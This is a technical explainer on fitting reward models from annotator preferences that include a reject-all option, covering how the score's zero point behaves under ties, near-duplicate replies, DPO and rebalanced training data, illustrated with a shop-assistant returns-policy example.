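| What goes into training | Push on the polite reply | Push on the curt reply | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator chooses the polite reply | +0.33 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| Annotator chooses the curt reply | −0.67 | +0.91 | +0.24 |
| Annotator rejects both | −0.67 | −0.09 | −0.76 |
| Developer discards the rejection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
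| Bradley–Terry, polite reply wins | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |

When an annotator rejects every response, training on that rejection lowers the score of every candidate, while discarding it leaves the scores unchanged. With training, the polite reply's score falls most because the model had predicted that annotators would choose it. The curt reply's score barely changes because it was already low.

The last column shows how the reject-all option sets the zero. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, one score gains exactly what the other loses, so no comparison pushes the pair up or down together. With the reject-all option, each acceptance pushes the pair up by 0.24 and each rejection pushes it down by 0.76. The two balance when annotators reject the pair 24% of the time, which is the rate that scores of 1 and −1 predict. If annotators reject it more often, the scores fall until the predicted rate matches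 the actual one.

For a single pair, the log-likelihood has a unique maximum once annotators have given each of the three answers at least once, whereas the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood reaches its maximum along a whole line of reward values.

When the annotator picks the polite reply, the curt one's score drops by 0.09, even if she would happily have sent it too. This doesn't bias the score if the model of her choices is right. She occasionally picks the curt reply, which raises its score by much more, and over many judgements the increases and decreases balance when the score is at its correct value.

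### What a score of zero means

Annotators who see a single response accept it 50% of the time if $R = 0$, 73% if $R = 1$, and 27% if $R = -1$. If the noise behaves as the model assumes, $\sigma(R)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers the response to nothing, so $R$, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, needs no separate calibration step to give a probability.

Rho and Lee call a response acceptable when $R$ is above zero, and they treat the sign as the average preference of a population of annotators. At exactly zero, half of that population would accept the response, which is not a high standard. A shop that wanted nine in ten annotators to approve of a reply would need a score of about 2.2.

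The split can also be read in two ways. Half the annotators might always send the reply and the other half never, or each of them might send it on some days and not on others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences associates the second reading with psychologists, who treated an individual's choices as inherently random, while McFadden treated each person's choice as determined by tastes that the analyst can't see. The formula is the same either way, and one judgement per annotator isn't enough to tell them apart. The difference may matter to the shop, because a reply that half its customers will always find inadequate needs a different fix from one that people are merely unsure about.

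The rejection rate for a whole set is harder to interpret because it depends on the number of responses as well as their scores. If two responses both score zero, the three options (either response or neither) have equal weight, so annotators reject the pair one time in three. They would reject four such responses one time in five and nine one time in ten, even though the responses in the larger sets are no better. The rate falls because the model draws noise separately for each response, and more draws make it more likely that at least one response will beat the threshold by chance. Separate draws make sense if the responses really differ and may appeal to different people, but they make less sense for nine near-copies, which is a problem for the choice of model.

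The same effect applies to bad replies. Annotators would accept a reply scored −2 12% of the time if they saw it alone, but would accept one of four such replies 35% of the time. Developers who compare rejection rates between two systems therefore have to show the same number of responses for each. A response that someone chose over rejection can still have a negative score, because one choice is noisy and the score summarises what many choices would show. For example, the polite but wrong reply at the 14-day shop has a score of −1 and still wins 26% of its comparisons.

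### Where the zero cancels

Much of the usual pipeline does not use the reward's zero. For example, best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so if the system must return a response, replacing $\tilde R$ with $R$ does not change which one it selects.

It also makes no difference to the ideal result of KL-regularised training. This is reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the language model that the developer started with, and the penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best possible policy, meaning the best rule for assigning probabilities to responses:

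$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}} .$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting $C(x)$ from the reward multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by $e^{-C(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues group rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt into one class, and prove that all rewards in a class lead to the same preferences and the same best policy.

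Suppose the support assistant's language model starts out giving the polite and curt replies 50% of the time each, and $\beta$ is 1. After ideal training, it gives the polite reply 88% of the time at both the shop that allows 60 days and the shop that allows 14. Although the second reward model scored both replies as unacceptable, training on its scores still produced a more polite wrong answer.

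The offset cancels out at the end point of training, but it can still matter during training. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier developers shifted the average reward to zero to reduce its variance. A developer may want to do the same with a normalised reward during reinforcement learning, then restore the original zero before using the score to judge whether a response is acceptable.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this cancellation. It trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for the best policy to get

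$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the denominator, a sum over every response the language model could write. Nobody can compute that sum exactly, and they describe even estimating it as expensive. In a comparison between two responses it drops out, because both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$.

The $Z(x)$ term no longer cancels when annotators can reject every response, because rejection has a score of exactly zero and no $Z(x)$ of its own. The predicted rejection rate therefore depends on a term that DPO was designed to avoid. A developer who wanted to train on rejections this way would have to estimate that term or have the network predict it for each prompt. The first term alone can't replace $R$, because it is zero when the trained model is exactly as likely to produce the response as the starting model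 was, whether or not the response is acceptable. A positive value means that training made the response more common, which can easily happen to the better of two bad replies.

### Where it doesn't cancel

The zero matters when a response is compared with something other than another response to the same prompt, most obviously with handing the customer to a colleague who would answer in about ten minutes. At the 14-day shop, the polite reply scores −1 and the handover scores 0, so the customer should go to the colleague. At the other shop, the polite reply scores 1 and should be sent.

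Training can also use the zero if the language model can choose to send nothing. Rho and Lee don't try this, but the result follows from their formula. Suppose the assistant has a third action, passing the customer to the colleague, which earns a reward of exactly 0, and suppose it starts with equal probabilities for all three actions. If $\beta$ is 0.25, the ideal policy hands over 98% of customers at the 14-day shop and 2% at the other. The threshold no longer cancels, because it is subtracted from the rewards for the two replies but not from the reward for handing over. This works only if the action has the same consequences as the rejection annotators had in mind, so a written apology doesn't qualify.

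Responses can also compete with responses to other prompts, for instance when a developer picks the best ones from a large pool to use as training examples. Scores are then compared across prompts, so a constant that differs from prompt to prompt can determine which responses are selected. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this effect by subtracting from each response's score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. After the subtraction, between 29 and 102 fewer of the 454 responses that each reward model selected came from the third of prompts with the best-rated candidates, and between 28 and 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated candidates.

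Subtracting an average is a bad way to set the zero because it hides whether the replies are acceptable. Four excellent replies to a prompt end up scattered around zero, and so do four terrible ones. Subtracting the acceptability threshold should leave the excellent replies positive and the terrible ones negative, but it still doesn't make $R$ a general measure of quality. The highest normalised reward in the pool goes to the reply that exceeds its own prompt's threshold by the most, which may be a pleasant answer to "Thanks, bye!" rather than a careful explanation of the returns policy.

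## Choosing a model for ties, near-duplicates and separate labels

The basic model has no outcome for a tie. It treats ten copies of one reply as ten separate chances to satisfy the annotator. If an annotator ranks two replies and then rejects both, the model can use the rejection but not the ranking. Each problem has at least a partial fix, and a team needs only the fixes for problems that appear in its own data.

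### Ties

An annotator who sees two correct, equally clear replies about the headphones will probably press "No difference". A developer whose model can't handle ties can make her choose anyway or discard the answer, and both distort the scores. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate the distortion from forced choices. They use the Rao–Kupper model, which dates from 1967 and lets a response win only if it beats the other by some margin. Write $\varphi = e^{r}$ for a response's strength, the exponential of its score. Then

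$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{\varphi_1}{\varphi_1 + \kappa\,\varphi_2},$$

where $\kappa \ge 1$ is the tie parameter, and whatever probability the two wins leave over goes to the tie. With $\kappa = 1$ there are no ties, and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose one response's true score is 1.0 higher than another's and $\kappa$ is 5, the value that worked best in Liu and colleagues' tests. If annotators have to choose, and pick at random whenever they would have called a tie, the paper's formula gives a learned gap of only 0.58. Discarding the ties would instead give a gap of 1.64. The better response stays ahead either way, so the error is tolerable for a developer who only wants a ranking, but not for one who wants to know how far a reply is from acceptable.

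Liu and colleagues had no human labels for ties, so they used two language models to look for them among more than 160,000 pairs in a public preference dataset. Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, which suggests that "equally good" needs as much explaining as "acceptable" does. The researchers then fine-tuned a small language model with and without the tie formula. The version with the formula did better as the share of tied pairs grew. It clearly outperformed the other version when all the pairs were ties, but that comparison favored it because the other version was learning from arbitrary winners.

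Ties don't supply the missing zero. If both strengths double, the chances of a win and of a tie stay exactly as they were.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, combine ties with rejections. They wanted to use all four buttons on Chatbot Arena, so they imagined a fictitious "bad" model with a score fixed at zero, which gives it a strength of 1. They call the result the grounded Rao–Kupper model:

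$$P(A) = \frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A + \kappa\varphi_B + 1}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{\varphi_B}{\varphi_B + \kappa\varphi_A + 1}, \qquad P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1+\varphi_A+\varphi_B}.$$

The tie again gets the remaining probability. If A has strength 2, B has strength 1 and $\kappa$ is 1.5, then A wins with probability 2/4.5, B with 1/5, and "both bad" with 1/4. That leaves about 0.11 for the tie. The table shows the probabilities for the same two answers under other tie parameters.

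| | $\kappa = 1$ | $\kappa = 1.5$ | $\kappa = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| B wins | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Both bad | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tie | 0 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

With $\kappa = 1$, this is the basic model with scores of 0.69 and 0. Raising $\kappa$ shifts votes from wins to ties and leaves the "both bad" share unchanged, so a developer can add a tie option to the model without moving the zero point.

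The formulas also follow from the basic model's noisy utilities. Suppose the voter rejects both answers when rejection has the highest utility. Otherwise, she picks the better answer if its utility is at least $\log\kappa$ higher than the other's, and calls a tie if it isn't. With independent Gumbel noise, these rules give exactly the probabilities above. So a tie means at least one answer cleared her threshold. Annotators who press "tie" for two equally unacceptable replies would raise the scores when they should lower them. The sample instruction avoids this by asking annotators who choose "No difference" whether the replies should be sent. A yes counts as a tie and a no as a rejection.

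Votes on Arena don't fit the model perfectly. Under the model, if voters became stricter and both strengths halved, to 1 and 0.5, "both bad" votes would rise from 25% to 40% and ties would fall from 11% to 7%. But when Chen and colleagues tracked pairs of unchanged models, "both bad" votes became more common while ties held steady. A tie parameter constant over time can't reproduce that, though it may be good enough for data from a single month.

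Frick and colleagues' network takes a prompt and outputs one score for each of up to 130 language models before any of them has answered. The network can predict that a model will be unreliable on returns policies, but its score is the same whether that model replies "14 days" or "60 days". To judge individual replies, a developer would keep the formulas and replace the language model's score with a reward model's score for the reply.

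The grounded version did well as a router, a system that sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025, Frick and colleagues put four sizes of it on Arena, choosing among 34 language models, and collected 8,616 votes. All four beat the best single model, and the top router had an Arena score of 1389, compared with that model's 1364. But a router uses only the order of the scores, so these results don't show whether the zero is accurate. Frick and colleagues also use the scores to estimate reliability, or how often a model's answer clears the voter's minimum. They estimate that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o-mini were about equally reliable at suspenseful horror stories but differed at arithmetic. That is plausible, but they don't report how well the grounded version predicts "both bad" votes, which would be the relevant test here.

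### Near-duplicates

The basic model predicts that annotators who see only a poor reply with a normalised reward of −2 will reject it 88% of the time. If they see ten copies of it, the predicted rejection rate drops to 42%, even though repeating a reply shouldn't make it more acceptable.

The cause is the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the standard counterexample, commuters are indifferent between driving and taking the bus. In Bierlaire's version in *Nested logit models*, the bus company paints half its buses red and half blue, and the predicted share of drivers falls from one half to one third. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for text. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats, adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" shouldn't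 make "dog" less popular, but the formula predicts that it will.

Near-duplicates in the training data cause a less obvious problem that may be worse. Suppose real annotators treat ten copies as one reply, and the reply is decent, with a reward of 1. They accept one of the copies 73% of the time, so each copy gets about 7% of the choices against 27% for rejection. The basic model scores the reply by the log-odds of one copy against rejection, which gives −1.3. A safety gate would then withhold a reply that most people would send. In general, $J$ copies lower the fitted score by $\log J$, so even two copies lower it by 0.69.

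Duplicates can distort the ranking too. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on sets with one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three fuller ones from GPT-4. The reward model learned to favour the short answer, even though a large majority preferred the fuller style. A reject-all option would not have helped, because the fuller answers split the majority's votes. If 70% of annotators want a full answer and divide evenly among the three, each gets 23%, while the short one gets 30%.

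Rho and Lee accept the assumption as a "tolerable approximation" when the prompt is fixed, and add that correlated alternatives would need a richer noise model. This seems optimistic for their own use, best-of-N sampling, because near-copies are most likely when all the candidates come from one language model and one prompt.

#### How far people depart from the assumption

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in 1.8 million Arena votes that the better of two similar models wins more often than their overall scores imply. This is expected if voters compare answers that share most of their strengths and faults on the few details that differ. For two versions of the same language model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The ratio was 1.26 for two sizes of model from the same generation and 1.12 for other models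 from the same company. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decided votes against its smaller sibling, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

Arena never shows more than two answers, so Bakshi and colleagues used four language models as judges to test what happens when a near-copy of one answer is added to the options. The near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as the bus example suggests, but the effect was small. It shifted the log-odds between that answer and a dissimilar one by 0.10, whereas an exact duplicate among equally good options would shift them by 0.69. When they compared choices within the same prompt, the average shift was only 0.03, and the interval included zero.

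Human ratings also offer some support. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, the unexplained parts of the ratings were correlated at 0.50 for two versions of a model and 0.14 for unrelated models. So the noise isn't independent, especially between related models. None of this measures how copies affect rejection, and two versions of a model are much less alike than two samples that differ by a comma. Bakshi and colleagues present the extension to reward models as a hypothesis. In one set of human judgements on summaries, pairs from the same model gave a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion alone.

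#### Letting replies share their noise

The nested logit is the usual repair. It puts similar options in a group, called a nest, whose members share part of their noise. Each option belongs to exactly one nest, and the developer estimates from data a number between 0 and 1 that measures how separate the members are, as Bierlaire explains in *Nested logit*. Call that number $\lambda$. If all the candidate responses are in one nest and rejection stands alone, the rejection rate is

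$$P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda}} .$$

For $J$ copies with the same score, the sum is $J e^{R/\lambda}$, so

$$P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+J^{\lambda}e^{R}} .$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the basic model. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, $J^\lambda$ approaches 1, and ten copies count as one.

Market researchers have long used this model for choices that include a "None" option. Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek (2008) list it alongside the plain and extended multinomial logit models, and *D-optimal conjoint choice designs with no-choice options for a nested logit model* (2010) describes it as appropriate for such data.

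A simpler rule depends only on the best response. In Chen and colleagues' description of Arena, the voter rejects both answers when $\max(q_a,q_b)$ is below her threshold. Taken literally, this means a given pair is either always rejected or never rejected. If the threshold instead varies between judgements with logistic noise, the rejection rate is $1/(1+e^{\max R})$, which is also the nested logit's limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0. The table compares the three.

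| Replies on the screen | Basic model | Nested logit, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Best reply below a noisy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply at −2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Four copies at −2 | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| Ten copies at −2 | 42% | 70% | 88% |
| Two replies at 0 | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Replies at 1 and −1 | 24% | 27% | 27% |

The models give nearly the same results in the last row because a clearly worse reply adds little in any of them. Their results differ when the annotator sees several replies of similar quality. For ordinary pairs in which one reply is much better, a more complex model therefore isn't worth using.

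The most accurate column depends on the source of the noise. If annotators differ mainly in strictness, the noise is in the threshold, and all the replies on a screen pass or fail together. If they differ mainly in taste, each reply passes or fails independently. The two headphones replies probably involve both kinds of noise. Anyone who checks the 14-day policy rejects both replies, whatever she thinks of the greeting.

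The threshold rule predicts whether an annotator will reject every response, but not which response wins when the annotator accepts one. Chen and colleagues point out that their rule alone doesn't determine how often the stronger model wins. To train with it, a developer would have to add a Bradley–Terry term for the winner. Also, when an annotator rejects four replies, training with the threshold rule lowers only the highest score, whereas training with the basic model lowers all four.

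#### Estimating the overlap, or avoiding it

$\lambda$ can't be estimated from a single pair. In the nested logit, the log-odds between two responses are $(R_1-R_2)/\lambda$, so a large gap in quality and a small $\lambda$ have the same effect. One pair gives only two log-odds, and the model has three unknowns. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a different noise distribution: the correlation between responses' noise can be learned from choices among three responses but not from comparisons of two. Rejection is a third option, but it is the same on every screen, so the result doesn't automatically cover it.

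Showing some replies alone lets us estimate $R$ and $\lambda$ separately. The log-odds of accepting something from a set of $J$ copies are $R + \lambda\log J$, which is just $R$ when a reply is shown alone. Suppose annotators accept a reply 12% of the time when it is shown alone and accept one of four near-copies 21% of the time. The log-odds rise from −2.0 to −1.3, and dividing the increase of 0.7 by $\log 4$ gives $\lambda$ = 0.5.

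Without such data, a developer might take a value of $\lambda$ from Arena. In the nested logit, Bakshi and colleagues' multiplier is $1/\lambda$, so 1.37 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.73. Ten copies at −2 would then have a rejection rate of 58%, which is still far from 88%. True near-copies need a smaller $\lambda$ and replies that differ in substance need a larger one, so using a single value for every screen is a compromise.

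It is usually easier to remove near-copies before annotators see them. Similar wording is simple to detect, and in the newer Arena dataset it predicted the decisiveness of votes better than similar meaning did. For rejection, though, shared claims may matter more than shared words. A filter that compares wording would keep both headphones replies, even though the same error makes both unacceptable.

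If a dataset already contains copies, the developer can reweight them. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding near-duplicates to an ordinary preference dataset can substantially change the learned rewards, and that giving less weight to responses that resemble many others keeps the rewards stable. In a small case study with language models as annotators, duplicates changed the standard rewards much more than the weighted ones. The method doesn't include a reject-all option, but similar weighting can be used with one. If each of $J$ copies gets a weight of $1/J$ in the basic formula, the rejection rate is $1/(1+e^R)$, the same as for one reply.

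The evidence in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) is discouraging for scoring all the candidates together, though that might seem a more natural way to recognise duplicates. The paper covers models that sort user queries into categories, including Kev-4B, which scores every option separately. Adding a clone lowered the correct option's log-odds by 0.56 in Kev-4B, close to the 0.69 that an even split would produce. Adding a single option hardly changed Kev-4B's log-odds between two others, but it typically shifted them by about 1 in another model, which had the whole list of options in its prompt. The flaw in separate scoring is predictable, and a developer can correct it with a formula.

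### Acceptability labels alongside a ranking

When an annotator following the sample instruction would send neither reply, the answer gives the basic model no ranking of the two. At the 14-day shop, where the replies score −1 and −3, this happens in 71% of answers.

The remedy is to treat rejection as a third item in the ranking. An annotator who prefers the polite reply but would send neither has ranked rejection first, the polite reply second and the curt one last. With the same Gumbel noise as before, the probability of a ranking is a chain of ordinary choices, first from all the items and then from those that remain:

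$$P(\text{reject} \succ \text{polite} \succ \text{curt}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{R_p}+e^{R_c}}\cdot\frac{e^{R_p}}{e^{R_p}+e^{R_c}} .$$

For the 14-day shop this is 0.71 × 0.88, or 0.62. The ranking with the two replies swapped has a probability of 0.08. If she would send the polite reply but not the curt one, rejection falls in the middle, and the probability is

$$\frac{e^{R_p}}{1+e^{R_p}+e^{R_c}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{R_c}},$$

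which comes to 0.25. Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model. It needs no new parameters and uses every answer except "No difference", which the tie formula covers. It does assume that the annotator applies one standard throughout. If she chooses on tone and then accepts or rejects on accuracy, no single score per reply will fit both answers.

Multi-label classification, where an item can have several correct labels, uses the same device. A news story might be about both politics and sport, so a system that ranks all the possible topics also needs a cutoff. In 2008 Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues proposed calibrated label ranking, which adds a virtual label to mark the cutoff. The training data place this label below every correct topic and above every incorrect one. The trained system then assigns the topics it ranks above the virtual label.

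The same method can be used with replies instead of topics. Each "acceptable" label becomes a win over a virtual reply with a score of zero, and each "unacceptable" label becomes a loss to it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reply with score $R$ beats the virtual reply with probability $\sigma(R)$. The developer adds up the log-probabilities of whatever comparisons exist, including those against the virtual reply, so the method is useful when different people supplied the labels and the rankings, or when only some responses have labels. If the same annotator supplied several comparisons about one screen, they aren't independent, and the fit will look more certain than it is.

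*ZeroPoint* (2026) describes a decision model that gives each option an energy, where a lower value means a better fit. A reference state, trained on the same loss as the options, marks the level at which the model should abstain. Fixing the zero at this level didn't change which option the model chose, as theory predicts, but it slightly improved abstention when only the output layer was retrained. Most of the benefit came from training on examples in which no option was right. This suggests that the data matter more than the formula, so a team with a limited budget should collect rejections before refining it.

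*ZeroPoint* also warns that, with any virtual label, a text unrelated to the task can still appear to fit one of the options. The zero separates acceptable from unacceptable replies of the kind annotators saw, but it doesn't detect unfamiliar input.

### Rejections in direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the reward model and use DPO to train the language model directly on preferences. Ties cause no difficulty for DPO, because the tie formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Liu and colleagues used DPO with ties in their experiments, but rejections are harder to handle this way.

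DPO represents a response's reward through the change in its probability during training. Write

$$s(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad R(x,y) = s(x,y) + b(x), \qquad b(x) = \beta\log Z(x).$$

The language model supplies $s$, while $b$ contains the sum that nobody can compute. It cancels between two responses but not against rejection, whose score is fixed at zero. The rejection rate for a pair is therefore

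$$P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{b(x)}\big(e^{s(x,y_1)}+e^{s(x,y_2)}\big)} .$$

In the earlier example of the two shops, which had only the polite and curt replies and a $\beta$ of 1, ideal training raised the polite reply's probability from 50% to 88% at both shops. Its $s$ is therefore $\log(0.88/0.5)$, or 0.57, at both, and the curt reply's is −1.43. At the 60-day shop, $b$ is 0.43, which brings the polite reply to its correct score of 1. At the 14-day shop, $b$ is −1.57, which brings it to −1. The trained language models are identical, so only $b$ distinguishes a good answer from a misleading one. A developer who set $b$ to zero would predict a rejection rate of 33% at both shops, when the true rates are 24% at the 60-day shop and 71% at the 14-day shop.

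The obvious solution is to give the network a second output that predicts $b$ from the prompt. The gradient for $b$ is the observed outcome (1 if the annotator accepted any response, 0 if she didn't) minus the predicted probability of acceptance, so $b$ falls on prompts where annotators reject more often than predicted.

This output is consistent with the language model whatever value of $b$ the network learns. Substituting $R = s + b$ into the definition of $Z$ gives $Z = e^{b/\beta}$, because the language model's probabilities add up to 1. So the preferences train $s$, the rejections mostly train $b$, and together they give a usable $R$. However, this is only a derivation, with no results to support it as a method. The developer also has to train something very like a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid.

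Two other methods train the language model on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each response, with no comparisons. Both need a reference point that separates good responses from bad ones, and both use one that is easier to compute than $b$. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced one of these methods, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), in 2024. KTO compares a response's log-ratio with an estimate of how far the language model has moved overall from its starting point. In practice, it uses one estimate for a whole batch of prompts.

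*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) trains $s$ to classify responses as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and proves that the classification loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. Subtracting a constant $\delta$ from $s$ tightens the bound. For one good and one bad response, the best constant is the midpoint of their rewards, so the method uses the midpoint between the average rewards of the two groups. If thumbs-up responses average 3 and thumbs-down responses average −1, $\delta$ is 1.

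Neither reference point is an acceptability threshold, because both are shared across prompts, while $b$ varies by prompt. The midpoint also depends only on the two groups' averages, not their sizes, so it would be the same whether people rejected 10% of responses or 90%.

A more basic limit is that a language model's probabilities add up to 1, so training can't make every response to a prompt more likely. If any reply to an easy question would do, $s$ still has to stay near or below zero for many good replies. With $\delta$ at 1, most of them would look unacceptable.

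Labels have an advantage over comparisons for improving the language model itself. If both headphones replies get a thumbs-down, training can lower the probability of both, which leaves more probability for replies that nobody has judged yet, such as "14 days". An ordinary preference pair would still raise the probability of the polite wrong reply relative to the curt one. Calibrated label ranking uses the same labels to fit an explicit score with its own zero, so it suits a developer who wants to check replies before sending them.

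### Matching the data to a model

A team that follows the sample instruction should probably remove near-duplicates first and then fit the three-item ranking model, adding a tie parameter if annotators often choose "No difference".

| Data and problem | Model | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A winner or a rejection, from clearly different replies | Multinomial logit | Few near-copies |
| The same, plus a tie button | Grounded Rao–Kupper, with a score for each reply | A tie means that at least one reply is acceptable |
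| Sets that contain near-copies | Multinomial logit after removing or down-weighting copies; otherwise nested logit | Some replies shown alone, to estimate $\lambda$ |
| Similar replies that annotators accept or reject together | Best reply below a noisy threshold | A separate term for which reply wins |
| A ranking and an acceptability answer from the same annotator | Plackett–Luce with rejection as an item | One standard for both answers |
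| Rankings and labels from different people | Calibrated label ranking with a virtual reply at zero | Similar standards in both groups |
| Labels on single replies only | Logistic regression on $R$ | Replies judged alone may look worse |
| Rejections, but no separate reward model | DPO with a learned $b(x)$ | Untested |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, only to improve the language model | KTO or Binary Classifier Optimization | Zero doesn't serve as a pass mark |

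## Training on real rejection rates and testing the zero

In all of these models, the zero depends on how often annotators reject responses in the training data. Engineers often balance rare and common classes when they train classifiers, and may want to do the same here. Suppose the shop collects 1,000 comparisons and annotators reject both replies in 100 of them. If an engineer randomly drops 800 of the other 900 to leave 100 of each kind, the reward model should still rank replies correctly, but its zero will be in the wrong place.

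### What balancing does to the scores

Rho and Lee give a formula for the error. Write $Q(i)$ for the real share of comparisons in which annotators take option $i$, and $H(i)$ for its share in the training data, with $i=0$ for rejection. The reward model then learns

$$R'(x,y_i) = R(x,y_i) + \left[\log\frac{H(i)}{Q(i)} - \log\frac{H(0)}{Q(0)}\right].$$

If the shop shows its two replies in random order, annotators choose each position 45% of the time and reject both 10% of the time. Balancing changes these shares to 25%, 25% and 50%. The bracket is $\log(0.25/0.45) - \log(0.5/0.1)$, or about −0.59 − 1.61 = −2.2. A reply with a true reward of 2, which 88% of annotators would accept if they saw it alone, therefore gets a fitted reward of −0.2, and a safety gate at zero would withhold it.

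The formula follows from a general rule in Imbens (1992), *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*. The choice probabilities in a resampled dataset are the real probabilities, each multiplied by its option's $H/Q$ and then rescaled so that they add up to 1. In the multinomial logit, multiplying an option's weight by a number is the same as adding the number's logarithm to its score. Balancing made the odds of acceptance nine times smaller, which is the same as subtracting $\log 9$, or about 2.2, from the score for acceptance.

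The same shift applies to easy and hard prompts. The table assumes that both replies to a prompt are equally good.

| Prompt | Real rejection rate | Rate after balancing | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 16% | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Typical | 10% | 50% | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Hard | 50% | 90% | −0.7 | −2.9 |

Discarding every rejection, as NVIDIA's researchers did, is the limiting case in the other direction. As $H(0)$ approaches zero, the bracket grows without bound. If a developer kept the reject-all term in the loss but had no rejections to train on, every comparison would push the scores up until training stopped, and only the differences between scores would be meaningful.

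### Putting the zero back

Rho and Lee conclude that developers must not rebalance the data. They cite Manski and Lerman's *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (1977), which is also the source of a standard correction for rebalanced data. Economists want such a correction because interviewing train passengers at the station is cheaper than finding them by calling random households. Imbens notes that Manski and Lerman dealt with the case where the researcher knows the real shares exactly. Their method multiplies each observation's contribution to the log-likelihood by $Q/H$. In the shop's balanced data, each acceptance gets a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each rejection a weight of 0.2. The 100 rejections then count as 20 and the 100 acceptances as 180, which restores the 10% rejection rate.

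choicer's *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, a tutorial for a statistics package, tries this on simulated data. Four products had real shares between 15% and 36%, and the sample contained 300 buyers of each. An ordinary fit predicted shares of about 25% for all four, while the weighted fit came within 0.3 percentage points of every real share.

The developer can also train on the balanced data and add 2.2 to every score afterwards. This works because fitting a multinomial logit without correcting for how the data were sampled biases only the constants, a result that *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples* (Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden, 2006) calls well known. The advice never to rebalance is therefore too strong, because a developer who knows the real rejection rate can recover the zero either way.

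Adding a constant is easier, but it relies more heavily on the choice model. *The Logit Model and Response-Based Samples* advises researchers against relying on this property unless they really believe the logit model, and suggests Manski and Lerman's weights instead. Bierlaire and colleagues tested a nested logit on simulated travellers choosing between a train, a car and a planned high-speed line. They drew samples in which 60% had taken the train, compared with 13% of the population, and the ordinary fit got most of the parameters significantly wrong.

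Their samples included train and car users at different rates, though the two options shared a nest. Dropping acceptances at random treats all the replies in a nest alike. If rejection stands outside the nest, as in the nested logit described earlier, the formula shows that adding 2.2 still works. Adding 2.2 doesn't work for the tie model or the three-item ranking. In the ranking, an annotator who would send the polite reply then compares the curt one with rejection, and balancing doesn't change how she makes that second comparison. No single constant can correct both steps, so a team that uses the ranking model should use weights.

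Imbens describes Manski and Lerman's weighted estimator as inefficient, meaning it needs more data than necessary for the same precision. Rho and Lee's advice is therefore a sensible default for a small dataset, because annotators' time is the main expense and dropping 800 judgements saves only some computing. The corrections are more useful to a company with millions of acceptances and a few thousand rejections.

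A team can also distort its sample without balancing anything. If the shop builds its dataset from 500 chats that customers complained about and 500 that they didn't, it has sampled by outcome, as the researcher at the station did. Sampling by type of prompt is safe because the reward model learns how people choose given the prompt, so the shop can collect as many questions about returns as it likes. It can even pick prompts on which annotators rejected earlier replies, if it trains only on new judgements collected for those prompts.

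Balancing separately within each type of prompt does more harm than balancing the whole dataset. If annotators reject 30% of pairs for returns questions and 5% for greetings, the two shifts are −0.8 and −2.9. A single constant can't undo both, and the reward model would learn to score the shop's replies to both types of prompt as equally acceptable.

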